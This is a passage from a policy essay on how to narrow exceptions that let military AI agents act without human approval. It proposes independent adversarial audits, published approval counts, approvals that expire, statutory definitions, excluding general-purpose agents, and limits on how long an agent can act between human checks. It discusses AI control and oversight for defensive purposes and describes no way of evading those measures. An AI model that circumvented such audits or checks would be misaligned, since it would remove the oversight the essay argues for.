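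Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) takes a less optimistic view of such agreements, arguing that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. It proposes new models, such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. That distinction would be hard to maintain if the same model could coordinate both drones and delivery vans. Definitions could also cause trouble, because Russian manufacturers routinely describe their automated weapons as using AI whether or not they involve machine learning, as Allen observed in his CSIS article.

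A country may also have reasons to restrict an agent that don't depend on its rivals. The essay *The Hopium Wars* argues that if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence, the only winners will be machines. Aguirre compares this to the late Cold War, when both sides understood that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker. A government that accepted this argument would avoid uncontrollable AI for its own sake and would need less reassurance about its rivals. The argument doesn't extend to ordinary drones, which endanger the enemy far more than their owner. Secrecy therefore matters most for capable but controllable weapons, where each side could gain by cheating.

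### What would make an exception tighter

The directive and the EU Act show what drafters of a tool-only rule might avoid. None of the following changes requires a ban on autonomous weapons.

An outside reviewer could examine each system before the department developed it and again before fielding. Aguirre's scheme requires independent audits of systems that are strong in two of his three properties. The auditors would attack a system to find its weaknesses, sometimes with access to its inner workings. Auditors of military AI would need security clearances and would have to work for someone other than the defence department. The exception would be strictest if they could refuse approval, but a department fighting a war would resist that. A weaker version would let the department overrule them if it sent their objections to the legislature. In either version, the auditors should also assess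 whether the system would create abilities that are hard to keep within the armed forces, a question the directive omits.

The department could also publish how many systems it submitted, approved, refused and exempted by waiver each year, which would reveal little about any individual weapon. The counts should also include agents that don't select targets, because otherwise they would omit the reconnaissance and supply work in the drone example. Rivals might not believe the figures, but legislators could at least see whether the exception was growing.

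Every approval could expire after a fixed time, perhaps two years, or sooner if the developer replaced the underlying model. The department would then have to show that it still needed the system. The ten-year expiry period in the 2012 directive would be far too long for software that companies retrain every week. Waivers should expire sooner, perhaps after 90 days, because an urgent need that lasts for years leaves enough time for a proper review. Officials might renew approvals automatically, so the outside reviewer should see the renewals too.

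Putting the exception in a statute would stop the department from widening it on its own, but a statutory exception can still be broad. The EU's exclusion is already law, and it is broader than the Pentagon's internal policy. The statute would also need to define its terms, particularly what counts as an action and as a person's approval, or officials could widen the exception by reinterpreting them.

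The most useful change would be to exclude general-purpose agents from the exception. Officials could still approve a weapon that chooses its own targets if it performed a fixed list of tasks, but they couldn't authorise a general model to act without a person's approval, even if it passed its tests. Aguirre's definition of generality would be a reasonable starting point, since its criteria are whether a system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones.

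In the valley, a general model could still read the commander's order, combine the reports and propose a plan. The commander would approve particular flights and attacks, and narrow software would carry them out. If the radio failed, the drones would finish what the commander had approved or return. A drone could attack a fourth launcher only if senior officials had already approved it to hunt that type of launcher by itself. This resembles what Aguirre calls a composite system. In such a system, people can monitor how separate components work together, and no component is both highly general and highly capable.

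The bar would make the force slower to react, and a rival whose agent could improvise after losing contact might have an advantage. A less severe alternative would limit how long a general agent could work between human checks. The Brazilian proposal supports such a limit on practical grounds, because language-model agents accumulate errors over long sequences of actions. An agent might be allowed to reposition unarmed drones for ten minutes, while attacks would always need approval. This limit would be easier for an army to accept, but it would let developers keep working on general agents, and they would have an incentive to ask for a longer interval each time the agents improved.

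The bar would also be hard to enforce in borderline cases. Companies make small, specialised models by training them on the output of large general ones, so a rule based on a model's origins would catch too much. Reviewers would have to test what the fielded system can do, both as it is and after modest modification. They would get some cases wrong, but misjudging whether a drone's target recogniser is too general would do much less damage than an exception with no test for generality.
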